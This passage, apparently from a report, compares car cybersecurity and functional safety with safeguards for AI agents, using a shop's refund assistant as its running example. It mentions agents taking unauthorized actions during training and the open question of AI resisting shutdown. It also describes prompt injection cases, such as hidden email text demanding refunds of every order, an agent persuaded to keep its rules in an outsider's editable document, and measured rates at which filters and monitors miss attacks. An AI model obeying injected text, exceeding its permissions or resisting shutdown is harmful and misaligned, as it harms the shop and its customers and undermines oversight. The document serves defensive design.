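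CaMeL's later results weaken the broadest reading of the argument, because they show that a system can stop outside text from adding steps to a plan. They do not refute the narrower reading, because a false statement can still determine which of the planned steps the program takes. Peters-Gill and colleagues do not count this as a failure. If the refund program has a step that pays whenever a customer reports a promise, a liar will get paid. But the liar can get only what the shop has written into the program, which is far less than a refund of every order.

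Christodorescu and colleagues doubt that anyone can build provable security on a model's judgement alone, and recommend correcting that judgement with reliable outside information. In their example, another program corrects a voice assistant's mistakes by checking which apps the user has installed. Similarly, a shop can check most customers' claims against its order records and the courier's tracking data. An assistant that manages someone's inbox, however, reads claims about meetings, contracts and family emergencies, and for many of them the only evidence is the email itself.

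## Controlling what people and AI agents may do

A false claim that nobody can check does less damage if an AI assistant has little power to act on it. Under what security engineers call least privilege, each person or program should have only the permissions its task requires. Carmakers apply this principle by separating a car's networks and locking its diagnostic functions.

### Network zones and diagnostic locks

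Most modern cars have several internal networks. The brakes, steering and engine might share one, the doors and lights another, and the entertainment system, which connects to phones and the internet, a third. A gateway joins these networks and forwards only the messages on its approved list. For example, the entertainment system may receive the car's speed, so that it can turn up the music on the motorway, but the gateway blocks any brake command the system sends. An attacker who takes over the entertainment system must also defeat the gateway to reach the brakes.

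Mechanics need functions that drivers should never use, such as opening the brake valves one at a time to let air out, or replacing a control unit's software. Many cars protect these functions with a method called seed and key:

1. The mechanic's diagnostic tool asks a control unit for access.
2. The control unit sends a random number, the seed.
3. The tool puts the seed through a secret calculation and returns the result, the key.
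4. The control unit does the same calculation and unlocks the functions if the results match.

An attacker can't reuse a recorded key, because the next seed will be different. But every diagnostic tool contains the secret calculation, and anyone who extracts it from one tool may be able to unlock a whole model range. Some keys are also short. A 16-bit key has 65,536 possible values, so if the control unit pauses for ten seconds after every third wrong key, random guessing takes about 61 hours on average.

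Seed and key proves only that the tool contains the secret. Newer cars can use certificates instead. The tool signs the random number with a private key and presents a certificate from the carmaker, which can state what the holder may do and until when. One mechanic's certificate might allow reading fault codes, while another's also allows installing new brake software.

### The Jeep Cherokee and the Kia dealer website

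In July 2015, the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took control of a Jeep Cherokee from miles away while a *Wired* journalist drove it on a motorway. They switched on the wipers and cut the transmission, so pressing the accelerator no longer moved the car. Later, in a car park, they disabled the brakes at low speed.

The Jeep's entertainment system accepted commands over the mobile phone network without a password. Its main processor could not send messages to the brakes, but a second chip in the same unit was wired to the car's internal networks. That chip accepted new software from the main processor without checking a signature. The researchers rewrote that software to send any messages they chose, and there was no gateway between the entertainment system and the brakes.

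Fiat Chrysler recalled about 1.4 million vehicles and sent owners a software update on a USB stick, while the phone company blocked the connection the researchers had used. These fixes closed that route, but another bug in the entertainment system could have exposed the same wiring. Fiat Chrysler later fitted newer models with a gateway that blocks most diagnostic commands from unauthenticated tools.

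A gateway in the car offers little protection when the carmaker's own servers send the command. In June 2024, Sam Curry and three other researchers found that they could register as a dealer on a Kia website. The dealer account let them look up a car owner's name and contact details, then make themselves the car's main user. With only a number plate, they could locate, unlock and start the car in about 30 seconds. The owner received no warning. Kia fixed the fault in August, before the researchers published it.

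Every request carried a valid credential, so authentication worked. Kia's servers failed at authorization, which determines what an authenticated user may do. They did not check that a new dealer account belonged to a dealer. They also let every dealer reassign any car, although a dealer only needs to reassign cars it is selling. Limiting dealers to those cars would have made a false dealer account far less useful.

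### Who may change the assistant

The refund assistant probably has an equivalent of Kia's dealer website, a page where staff edit its system prompt. Anyone who can use that page can change every refund decision. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began mentioning claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. xAI said someone had changed the system prompt without authorization and bypassed its review process.

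The shop and the AI company can divide these permissions roughly as follows:

| Change | Who may propose it | Who has to approve it |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights and adapters | The AI company's engineers | A second engineer, then the shop after its own tests |
| The AI company's safety filters | The AI company's engineers | Its safety staff |
| System prompt and refund policy | The support manager | A second employee |
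| Payment limits | The support manager | The head of finance |

The head of finance approves payment limits because a support manager judged on how quickly customers get answers has a reason to raise them.

The assistant should not be able to change any of these. *Caging the Agents* describes OpenClaw, a widely used framework whose agents can edit their own instruction files. This lets an agent learn from conversations, but it also means that the effects of a successful prompt injection can last beyond the conversation. In an experiment the paper cites, an outsider persuaded an agent to keep some of its rules in an online document that the outsider could edit. The shop should store the assistant's notes about customers separately from its instructions and give it write access only to the notes.

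### An identity for the agent

Limiting what AI agents may do became more urgent in 2026. According to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 cases between July and October in which agents took unauthorized actions during training or evaluation.

Although letting an AI agent use an employee's login is the simplest way to give it access, the agent can then do everything the employee can, and nobody can tell from the logs which of them acted. Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, rejects this approach in MeriTalk's *Agencies Urge AI Agent Access Limits, Weigh Human Oversight* (2026): "I would not want to give an agent my privileges or roles."

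In Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026), Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, recommends giving every agent its own identity. When an agent works for a particular person, each request should also carry that person's identity, and the agent should be able to do only what both it and that person are allowed to do.

An agent that sorts support tickets, Thakker's example of one that works for the business as a whole, needs only its own identity. The refund assistant also works for the business, but it pays money to the person whose email it is reading, so the shop should attach that customer's identity to every refund request. The assistant may refund any order, but a customer may claim only for their own, so the permissions they share cover only that customer's orders.

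### Permission for one task

An agent's identity does not determine what it may do at a given moment. Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority* gives the example of Emily, an employee who asks an assistant to get her access to a dashboard. The assistant shows her the exact request it will make. When she confirms, the system records the assistant, her account, the dashboard and the one permitted action, submitting a single request for viewing access. The permission expires if unused. If the connection fails and the assistant repeats the request, the system returns the original tracking number instead of creating a second request. The same technique would keep the refund assistant from paying twice when a reply is lost.

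Developers can build much of this with OAuth, the standard that lets people give an app limited access to an account without sharing their password. One extension, Token Exchange, records both the agent and the person it acts for. Another, Rich Authorization Requests, can limit a permission to one action on one resource. Ordinary OAuth permissions are broader: a permission such as "read files" does not specify which files the task needs or expire when the task ends (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026, *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*).

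Permissions should also shrink when one agent passes work to another. Surapani and colleagues mention macaroons, a type of credential to which any holder can add restrictions but from which nobody can remove them. They use message authentication codes like those in a car. Suppose the payment service has a secret key *k* and the shop's mail system issues a credential for one email:

*s*₀ = MAC(*k*, "pay refunds")
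*s*₁ = MAC(*s*₀, "customer 4711 only")
*s*₂ = MAC(*s*₁, "until 14:05")

The assistant receives the three phrases and *s*₂. The payment service repeats the calculation with *k* and compares the result with *s*₂. To remove the time limit, the assistant would need *s*₁, which it cannot work out from *s*₂. But it can add "at most 40 euros" by computing MAC(*s*₂, "at most 40 euros") before handing the credential to a second agent. The method works only if the payment service correctly interprets and enforces each phrase.

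### Credentials that expire or stay out of reach

A credential that works for five minutes is much less useful to a thief than one that works for a year. Thakker warns that agents often also hold a refresh token, a second credential that can obtain new short-lived ones, so a thief who copies it gains long-term access anyway. He suggests tying short-lived credentials to the machine that requested them, so that a copy won't work elsewhere. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting such credentials from misuse.

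The healthcare company in *Caging the Agents* found 12 keys in one agent's start-up file. Another agent's credentials were in a file that every program on the machine could read. The company solved this with a proxy, a separate program that holds the keys. The agent sends its request to the proxy, which adds the key and forwards the request, so the agent never has the key.

The company also restricts which internet addresses each type of agent can reach, much as a car's gateway restricts messages. Its development agents can reach GitHub but not the messaging services that its operations agents use. The company reported these practices itself, and it runs only nine agents. Thakker adds that storing keys on the same machine as the agent only moves them. The company's proxy runs beside each agent, so the protection it provides depends on how well the software separates the two.

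Short-lived credentials and proxies don't stop an agent from misusing access it is supposed to have. Thakker calls a proxy that adds credentials to any request "a confused deputy waiting for instructions".

### The confused deputy

The computer scientist Norm Hardy introduced this term in 1988 with a story about a compiler, a program that translates other programs. The compiler had permission to write to its company's system folder because it kept usage statistics there. It also let users choose a file for its debugging output. One user entered the name of the company's billing file, which the user had no permission to change. The compiler overwrote the billing records because the file was in the same system folder.

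A confused deputy is a program that someone manipulates into misusing its valid access rights. Authentication succeeds because the request does come from that program. In the Kia case, by contrast, the attackers obtained rights they should not have been given.

Prompt injection can turn an agent into a confused deputy, a program tricked into misusing its authority. In an example from Surapani and colleagues, an agent that should only summarise invoices passes an injected payment request to a finance agent, and the payment service pays because the request carries a valid credential.

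Hardy's remedy was to give the program the right to use a file together with the file's name, instead of relying on the program's own broader rights. If users had to supply a file they could already write to, the compiler could not have overwritten the billing records for them. At the shop, the mail system can issue each email with a credential that covers only the sender's orders, as in the macaroon example. Hidden text that asks for a refund on someone else's order then fails, even if the model obeys it. The sender can still try to get undeserved refunds on their own orders, so the shop also needs rules about when to pay.

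### A check before every tool call

An agent affects the world only through its tools, so the shop can have ordinary software check each tool call before it takes effect. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that does this. The system's policy lists rules that allow or forbid particular tools with particular arguments. Rules that forbid take priority, and the system blocks any call that no rule allows.

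A language model, called separately from the agent, writes the policy from the user's request. In the team's example, a user asks an agent to do the tasks in an email from Alice, so the first policy allows only a search for that email. The email asks for a summary of recent emails to be posted to the user's account on Slack, a workplace chat service. The model then proposes also allowing the tools for reading emails and posting to Slack. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the model restricts posting to that name. One of the recent emails contains an injected instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger, which the check blocks because no rule allows it.

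The injected text could also trick the model that writes the policy. Progent therefore compares each new policy *P′* with the old policy *P*. If *A*(*P*) is the set of tool calls that *P* allows, the system accepts the change automatically only when

*A*(*P′*) ⊆ *A*(*P*),

meaning that the new policy allows nothing the old one did not. A program called a solver tests this mathematically, without a language model. Any other change needs approval. In the tests, only 6 percent of the proposed changes did.

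The team tested Progent on agents running GPT-4o, with two standard sets of attacks:

| Test | Protection | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | None | 39.9% |
| AgentDojo | First policy, never changed | 2.5% |
| AgentDojo | Policy changes, all approved automatically | 1.0% |
| AgentDojo | A person reviews the first policy and every expansion | 0% |
| ASB | None | 70.3% |
| ASB | Policy changes, all approved automatically | 3.9% |
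| ASB | Rules written by people | 0% |

Agents completed about as many legitimate tasks with Progent's automatic policies as without them, whereas CaMeL's fixed programs prevented it from completing some tasks.

The team automatically approved every expansion to imitate a careless user, so the figures of 1.0 and 3.9 percent do not test the mathematical guarantee. They mostly show that a language model can write sensible policies. GPT-4o is also an old model. Only 6.8 percent of the attacks succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4 without Progent, and 0.5 percent succeeded with it.

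Most of the remaining failures on ASB involved attack tools with names and descriptions closely resembling those of legitimate tools. Shi and colleagues also exclude attacks that stay within an agent's permissions, such as persuading a shopping agent to prefer the attacker's product.

Surapani and colleagues compare different places to put such a check. A check close to the model has more information about the task, but an agent may find a way around it. A check in the payment service is harder to avoid but usually has less information about the reason for the payment. The shop should put its most important rules in the payment service, because they concern money and orders and do not depend on what the email meant.

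### The refund assistant's policy

A role such as "support assistant" is too broad for these decisions, as Surapani and colleagues observe, because permissions should vary with the customer and the case. The shop can write more specific rules:

| Rule | Source of the information | If the rule is not met |
|---|---|---|
| The order belongs to the sender | The mail system's check of the address, matched to a customer account | Refuse |
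| The refund is no more than the price paid, minus earlier refunds | Payment records | Refuse |
| The money goes back to the original card | Payment records | Refuse |
| The refund is at most 500 euros | The payment request | Wait for an employee's approval |
| The customer's refunds over 30 days total at most 500 euros, including this one | Payment records | Wait for an employee's approval |

None of this information comes from the model's description of the email. If the payment service relied on the assistant to identify the customer, hidden text could cause the assistant to give a false answer.

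The customer with the phone case, who hid an instruction to refund every past order, had spent 2,000 euros. If each order cost less than 500 euros, all of those refunds would satisfy the first four rules. The last rule, which is easy to overlook, lets the assistant pay out at most 500 euros in total before an employee has to look at the case. The payment service has to update the running total and make the payment as a single operation. Otherwise, two refunds processed at the same moment could both be checked against the old total.

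Surapani and colleagues name limits on combined actions as one of the main unsolved problems in agent authorization. Such limits are fairly simple for money, because a program can add up the amounts. They are harder for information, because an assistant with separate permission to read someone's calendar, location and contacts might work out a relationship that none of the three reveals alone.

Human approval works only if employees have time to consider each request. If 3,000 customers a day ask for refunds and 2 percent of the requests exceed the limit, employees have 60 to review. If the shop lowered the limit to 50 euros and half the requests exceeded it, employees would have 1,500 to review and would probably rush through most of them. Surapani and colleagues recommend showing the exact action, the data involved and what prompted it, rather than just asking whether to allow it. Employees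 should also approve refunds through a login the assistant cannot use, or it could approve its own requests.

### An agent without a fixed list of functions

The refund assistant's rules are easy to write because its job is narrow. Similarly, a car's control unit has a fixed list of functions, which changes only when the carmaker releases new software. Becker and colleagues could list 15 commands for a whole braking system, and engineers can decide before the car leaves the factory which messages the gateway should forward.

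A general-purpose agent chooses its own steps, so nobody can list them all in advance. Christodorescu and colleagues contrast agents with phone apps. An app's developer declares which permissions it needs, and others can examine the code to check whether it needs them. An agent has no such code to examine, because it works out what to do after receiving the task.

In one example, a user asks an agent to comment on issue 745 in a software project. The agent only needs to open that issue and write in its comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent only needs to read it. The shop could clear the agent's memory and work out new permissions for each task, which is safe but loses useful information. If the agent keeps its memory, text from the first task may influence the permissions for the second.

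Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask in the NIST paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* how to establish least privilege when an agent's actions may not be fully predictable. Progent is a partial answer because its permissions can change during a task. But someone still has to judge each expansion of those permissions, and a person who doesn't know which steps the task requires may approve too much.

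Permissions that are harmless on their own can also become dangerous when several agents work together. Suppose the shop's refund assistant automatically refunds customers for lost parcels, and the shop adds an agent that updates parcel records. The parcel agent has no access to money, but anyone who tricks it into marking a parcel as lost can trigger a refund.

Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, proposes a way to find such pairs. The method looks for cases where one agent can write something another can read, then measures how far apart in the company their permissions reach. The distance between two resources is

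*d* = *F* × 2^−(2*D* + 1),

where *F* ranges from 1 to 2 according to sensitivity, and *D* is the level of the smallest part of the company that contains both. If only the company as a whole contains both, *D* is 0 and *d* is at least 1/2. Within one department, *D* is 1 and *d* is between 1/8 and 1/4. A company that set its threshold at 0.3 would therefore flag pairs of agents whose permissions cross departments. Flagged pairs are only candidates for review, because Parisel's measure does not show that one agent actually influences the other. It could also miss the parcel example if both agents belonged to the same department.

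### Agent identity standards in late 2026

Several of the necessary standards already exist, but no established standard covers how to combine them in agents. Booth and colleagues list OAuth for permissions, OpenID Connect for logins, SPIFFE for identifying running programs, and SCIM for creating and removing accounts. The Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect agents to tools, already relies on OAuth. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, has published its own guide, *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026).

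NIST received more than 600 responses to its February paper. Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's identity programme, says in Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* (2026) that standards are normally much more mature when NIST starts this kind of project. More respondents favoured adapting existing standards than making bigger changes. Galluzzo also warns of consent exhaustion, in which people face so many requests for approval that they stop reading them.

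In October, Booth (2026) presented *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, a set of ten principles, on behalf of a team from NIST and the research organisation MITRE. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* (2026), they call for separate agent identities traceable to whoever launched the agent, minimal and temporary access, and records that the agent cannot alter. They also separate what an agent may do from what it decides to try. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet all ten.

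NIST plans to demonstrate working systems and publish a practice guide with example designs. In November, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) still described the project as planned. An international standard gives carmakers a procedure for unlocking a control unit, but the shop has to assemble its own procedure from several standards or accept whatever the AI company has chosen.

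## Independent safeguards and safe shutdown

The rules in the shop's payment service can fail too, for instance because of a bug or a wrong order record. A second safeguard helps only if it still works when the first has failed. Carmakers must show this whenever they rely on two safeguards to prevent the same hazard.

### Splitting a requirement between two parts

Suppose a car must never brake hard without a reason, and engineers have rated this requirement ASIL D. *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* (2020) points out that developing one complex program to level D may be too expensive or even impossible. ISO 26262 therefore allows ASIL decomposition, in which two redundant parts share the requirement and each gets a lower level. If ordinary quality management counts as 0 and levels A to D count as 1 to 4, the levels of the two parts must add up to the original level,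 so two B parts, or a C part and an A part, can together meet a level D requirement.

Decomposition requires each part to meet the original requirement on its own and the parts to be sufficiently independent (*Safety integrity framework for automated driving*, 2025). If they aren't sufficiently independent, both parts keep the original safety integrity level (*ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems*, 2019). Decomposition deals with systematic faults, so it does not relax the limits on random hardware failures (*ASIL Decomposition*, 2013).

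Independence includes freedom from interference, which means that no failure in one part causes another to violate a safety requirement. For example, an entertainment program that shares a processor with the brake software might overwrite its memory or use up its computing time. Car chips prevent this with protected memory areas and fixed time slots. Flaherty's *How AI impacts the qualification of safety-critical automotive software* reports a tool vendor's advice to confine AI to its own part of the system in the same way and check the data that comes out.

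Decomposition requires more than freedom from interference, because a common cause can still disable both parts. Two brake programs on separate chips cannot overwrite each other's memory, but they will produce the same error if both were built from the same wrong table of tyre grip.

The refund assistant needs this separation too. If the assistant and the payment check share a server, a flood of long emails could use up the memory and crash the check. The crash would merely delay refunds if the payment service is set to wait for the check's answer, but refunds would go out unchecked if the service pays by default.

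### A simple monitor for a complex function

Engineers can also give one part the full level D and the other only ordinary quality management. This suits a design in which a small, thoroughly tested monitor limits a complex function.

In rough outline, German carmakers' E-Gas concept for electronic throttles uses a complex program to calculate how much torque the engine should produce, based on the pedal, the cruise control and many other inputs. A much simpler program calculates the most torque the driver could reasonably want and reduces the engine's power if the actual torque stays above that limit. A separate chip keeps sending the processor test calculations and disables the throttle if the answers are wrong or late.

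The monitor only has to detect dangerous torque values, not calculate the best one, so the complex program could contain a neural network that nobody can fully verify.

*Ensuring Trustworthiness of AI-Enhanced Embedded Systems* (Scholz, Schäfer and colleagues, 2025) describes such a network, which replaces a sensor in an electric motor by estimating the sine and cosine of the rotor's angle from currents and voltages. A simple monitor could check that the squares of these two numbers add up to about 1, as they must for any angle. It could also reject impossible jumps in the angle, since at the test motor's speed of 6,000 revolutions per minute, the rotor turns only 3.6 degrees in a ten-thousandth of a second. But an estimate that was always 20 degrees off would pass both checks.

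The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), offers guidance rather than requirements on non-AI safety functions that supervise AI-controlled equipment in any industry. It sorts uses of AI partly by how much safety depends on the AI. In the easiest case, engineers have separated the AI from the safety function so well that the AI cannot affect it. In a harder case, the AI is outside the safety function but affects how often that function has to step in. For example, if the refund assistant requests an improper payment in 1 of 100 cases instead of 1 in 10,000, a payment check with the same miss rate will let through 100 times as many.

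### Filters, rules and a second model

Developers put several safeguards around a language model. NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails software, cited in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), can check the user's input, the documents the model looks up, its reply, and the data going into and out of its tools. A filter may block text or alter it, for instance by masking an address. According to *No Free Lunch with Guardrails* (2025), some filters are small classifiers, which are fast but handle complicated contexts poorly, while others are language models acting as moderators.

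*From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (2026) warns that an agent's refusal in words is not adequate evidence that its tool calls are safe. The refund assistant might write that it cannot help and still send a payment request, so checking its reply is not enough. Of these safeguards, the payment rules are the most like the throttle monitor, because they limit what the assistant does and the shop can test them completely.

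A second language model can review matters that no rule covers, such as whether a customer was joking, but nobody can verify the model as thoroughly as a torque limit. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) notes that the evidence for layered guardrails is mainly empirical and that they rarely guarantee safety. The value of layering therefore depends on how often the layers fail together.

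### The arithmetic of shared failures

Suppose two filters each miss 1 attack in 100, and either can block an email. If their misses are independent, 1 attack in 10,000 (0.01 × 0.01) gets past both.

Now suppose a tenth of each filter's misses have a shared cause, such as a language that neither filter handles well. Both filters then miss 0.1 percent of attacks for that reason, and each misses another 0.9 percent for reasons of its own. Together they miss

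0.001 + 0.009 × 0.009 ≈ 0.00108,

or about 1 in 925. The shared cause accounts for more than nine tenths of these misses, so improving the filters in other ways achieves very little. Even if each filter made only half as many misses of its own, the result would be about 1 in 980.

Filters can also fail together even if they share no parts or training data, because some attacks are harder to detect than others. Suppose 5 percent of attacks are hard, each filter independently misses a fifth of those, and both catch all the rest. Each filter misses 1 percent of attacks overall, but both miss the same attack in 1 of every 500 cases (0.05 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.002).

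*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) illustrates the extremes of correlation between failures with ten safety techniques that each fail one time in ten. All ten fail together once in 10 billion cases if their failures are independent, but one time in ten if the failures coincide perfectly.

Extra filters also cause more false alarms. If each of the two filters wrongly blocks 1 percent of honest emails, independently of the other, together they block about 2 percent. The shop could reduce false alarms to 1 in 10,000 honest emails by blocking only those that both filters flag, but then an attack would succeed whenever either filter missed it.

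### Whether different language models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for random guesses. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

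Forecasts show a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, while human forecasters' errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3. Neither study tested the models as safeguards.

Yang (2026) tested this in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, using 560 agent actions that a safeguard should block. Each action went to four language models and to 174 fixed rules that search the action's text for dangerous patterns.

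| Combination | Missed by each alone | Expected together if independent | Actually missed together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two language models | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Rules and one language model | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

The size of the overlap follows from a formula that Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give for two safeguards with miss rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ and correlation *ρ*:

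joint misses = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

The correlation *ρ* between Yang's two language models is about 0.43. Two filters with the same correlation that each missed 1 attack in 100 would together miss about 1 in 230. Choosing models from different companies helped only a little.

Rules helped much more. If referring an action to a person counts as a miss, the four language models together missed 19 of the 560 actions, and adding the rules reduced this to 2. Dung and Mai argue that a less reliable safeguard can be worth more than a better one if it fails in different cases, and Yang's results support them. Yang also tried adding more rules, which caught a fifth of the actions the old rules had missed. The combined system did not improve, because the language models already caught those actions.

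These results probably overstate how well the rules work, because the developers had improved the rules using many of the same test cases. The rules missed 53 percent of actions from an area they were not written for, mainly cloud computing. Yang did not test attackers who adapt to the safeguards. Yang found no clear sign of dependence between the rules and the models, but could not establish that they were independent.

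Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards around a small, older model with adaptive attacks. The baseline for shared failures was how often two separate runs of the same attack succeeded on the same requests with no safeguard. No pair of safeguards failed together clearly more often than that. Much of the overlap seems to arise because some harmful requests are easier to get answered than others. The strongest safeguard let through 3 percent of one attacker's requests and 19 percent of another's, so a miss rate measured against one attacker is a poor guide to the rate against another.

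If difficult cases cause most of the overlap, a second model that reads the same emails will struggle with the same ones as the first. The shop gains more from a safeguard that uses different information, such as the courier's tracking data.

### A layered classifier in use

In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic evaluate the filters the company built to stop its Claude models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An earlier version checked requests and replies separately, and testers got past it with conversations that were clearly harmful only when both were read together. The new version checks them together, in two stages.

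A probe, a simple formula applied to the model's internal calculations, first scores every conversation as the model writes. If the score is high enough, a second language model also scores the conversation, and the system refuses if the weighted average of the two scores is too high. Of the conversations in a month of real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5 percent to the second model, and the system would have refused 0.05 percent. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the system adds about 1 percent more computation, compared with 23.7 percent for the company's first classifiers.

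Testers made about 198,000 attempts over roughly 1,700 hours and found one serious flaw, a method that got detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions. The earlier version had 13 such flaws in 695,000 attempts. At that rate, testers would have found about 3.7 flaws in the new system, but they would still find one or none by chance about 12 percent of the time, so the improvement is likely but not certain. On about 7,000 stored conversations from earlier tests, the best probe alone missed about 1.4 percent of attacks.

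The probe and the second model complement each other, since their scores correlate less than those of two separate language models. But they are not independent safeguards in the car engineer's sense, because the second model never checks conversations the probe scores too low and so can't catch what the probe misses. The probe therefore has to pass on about 110 conversations for each one the system refuses.

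A low average rate of false alarms can also hide a high rate for some users. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the first classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5 percent of general chemistry questions but 26 percent of expert ones.

### Looking for shared causes

McDermid and colleagues suggest judging AI guardrails by common-mode analysis, in which engineers look for reasons several safeguards might fail in the same way at the same time. They expect two models trained on the same data to have similar limitations, and the same applies to a guardrail made by fine-tuning the model it guards. They are especially sceptical of "AI guarding AI", where the case for a system's safety depends on another AI's judgement.

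The shop could start with a list like this:

| Shared cause | What it can defeat | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewer is another copy of the assistant's model | The assistant's own judgement and the review | Use rules, or at least a different model |
| The reviewer reads the same email | Both, through the same hidden text | Show the reviewer only the order and the proposed payment |
| An order record is wrong | The payment rules and an employee who relies on that record | Check the courier's data |
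| One administrator can change every setting | All the safeguards | Separate the accounts |

This suggestion is good because the analysis costs little and finds weaknesses before an attacker does. The analysis is less complete than it would be for a car, because the shop doesn't know what data its rented models were trained on. The shop also has to test the safeguards on the same cases and count how often they fail together. To be 95 percent confident that the safeguards all miss fewer than 1 in 10,000 improper requests, the shop would need to test about 30,000 such requests without finding one that they all miss.

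### Stopping a car and stopping an agent

Once a safeguard detects a problem, the system needs a safe state. Switching off is enough for emergency braking, because the driver is still in control. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* points out that ISO 26262 was designed mainly for functions like this. But a car that drives itself at motorway speed has to keep steering and braking until it reaches a safe place. For software at ASIL C and D, the standard highly recommends graceful degradation, which means giving up less important functions to keep the essential ones (*Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*).

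A vehicle's attempt to stop safely can itself cause harm. In October 2023, another car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi in San Francisco. The taxi braked and hit her, then tried to pull over and dragged her about six metres. Pulling over is usually safer than blocking the road, but here the taxi should have stayed where it was.

The danger of stopping an agent depends on which step it has reached. Suppose the refund assistant pays a customer, records the refund and then sends an email. If someone halts it after the payment but before the refund is recorded, the order still looks unrefunded, and another program may pay again. Recording the refund before paying isn't safe either, because a halt between the two steps would leave a record of a refund that the customer never received.

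Databases solve this with transactions, which apply all of a group of changes or none. If the assistant stops halfway, the database rolls back to its earlier state. This works for the shop's own records but not for a bank transfer or an email. The shop should therefore record each payment before sending it and, after an interruption, ask the bank whether it went through before trying again.

The right response to a fault differs from one use to another:

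| Use of AI | Usually safe | When it is not |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot for general questions | Refuse | The user describes a medical emergency |
| Refund assistant | Hold the payment and hand the email to an employee | Nobody reads the held emails |
| Coding agent working on a copy | Roll back to the last saved version | It has already deleted data elsewhere |
| Agent moving records between databases | Finish or undo the current batch, then stop | Neither database has a complete copy |
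| Robot near people | Slow down, or make a protective stop | It is supporting a person who would fall |

Refusing a task is safe when doing nothing leaves people no worse off, and rolling back changes is safe when the operator still controls all of them. *Humanoid Factors* (2026) lists four options for robots: slowing down, a protective stop, a mode with fewer abilities, and handover to a person.

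A handover works only if the person taking over has enough time to act. An employee can review a held email the next morning, but a driver who has been reading a book may have only seconds to take over. In Yang's test, one model referred 47 of the 560 dangerous actions to a person. Its miss rate is 1.4 percent if people stop all 47, but 9.8 percent if nobody reviews them and they go ahead.

Stopping an agent should not depend on its cooperation. Dung and Mai consider it unclear whether AI systems will come to resist shutdown, and cite early evidence on the question. A shop that uses an AI assistant to issue refunds can stop the payments by cancelling the assistant's payment credential, which works whatever the model does. The shop should also hold any unfinished refunds for an employee to complete, or customers may not get their money.

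### One model, many users

Two safeguards can fail together within one shop, and thousands of shops can fail together if they rent the same model. Suppose 1,000 shops each have a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of a disastrous flaw. If each has its own system and the flaws are independent, about one shop a year has a disaster. If they share a model, a disaster happens in only about one year in 1,000, but it hits every shop. The average number of shops hit per year is the same, but a bank or courier that could help one shop recover could not help all 1,000 at once.

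McDermid and colleagues consider a case in which the booking systems for every form of transport fail in the same way at once, so travellers who cannot book a train cannot book a bus or a plane instead. They suggest that national AI regulators, rather than those for single industries, look at such risks.

Using different models reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Kim and colleagues simulated employers who each interview the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers chose applicants at random, about 0.3 percent of applicants would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 percent got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, but a good applicant underrated by one model is likely to be underrated by the others.

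Shops face the same difficulty when they choose a backup. A second AI company's model protects them if the first company's servers go down, but it may misread the same emails that the first one does. Employees are a better backup for those emails, provided the shop still has enough who know how to decide refunds.

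## Approving a system and its later changes

The shop can decide for itself whether its safeguards are good enough, but a carmaker needs type approval in countries that apply UN Regulation No. 155. Type approval is official permission to sell a vehicle design, given after an authority has assessed the maker and a sample car. The European Union has required cybersecurity approval for new car types since July 2022 and for existing ones since July 2024, according to *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, a page from the Vehicle Certification Agency, Britain's approval authority.

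### Certifying the maker, then the car

The authority first assesses the company. The carmaker describes its cyber security management system, which is the set of processes it uses to find risks, test cars, supervise suppliers and respond to attacks. These processes must cover a car type from development until the last car of that type is out of use. The Vehicle Certification Agency reads the documents and interviews the people involved. A company that passes receives a certificate valid for at most three years, and the authority may check at any time whether the company still qualifies.

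The carmaker then applies for approval of each vehicle type. It submits its risk assessment, the countermeasures it chose and the results of its own tests. The authority reviews these documents and tests a sample vehicle to check whether the countermeasures are in place, focusing on the risks the carmaker rated as high. For the car with automatic emergency braking, a tester might send forged brake messages through the diagnostic port and see whether the brakes respond.

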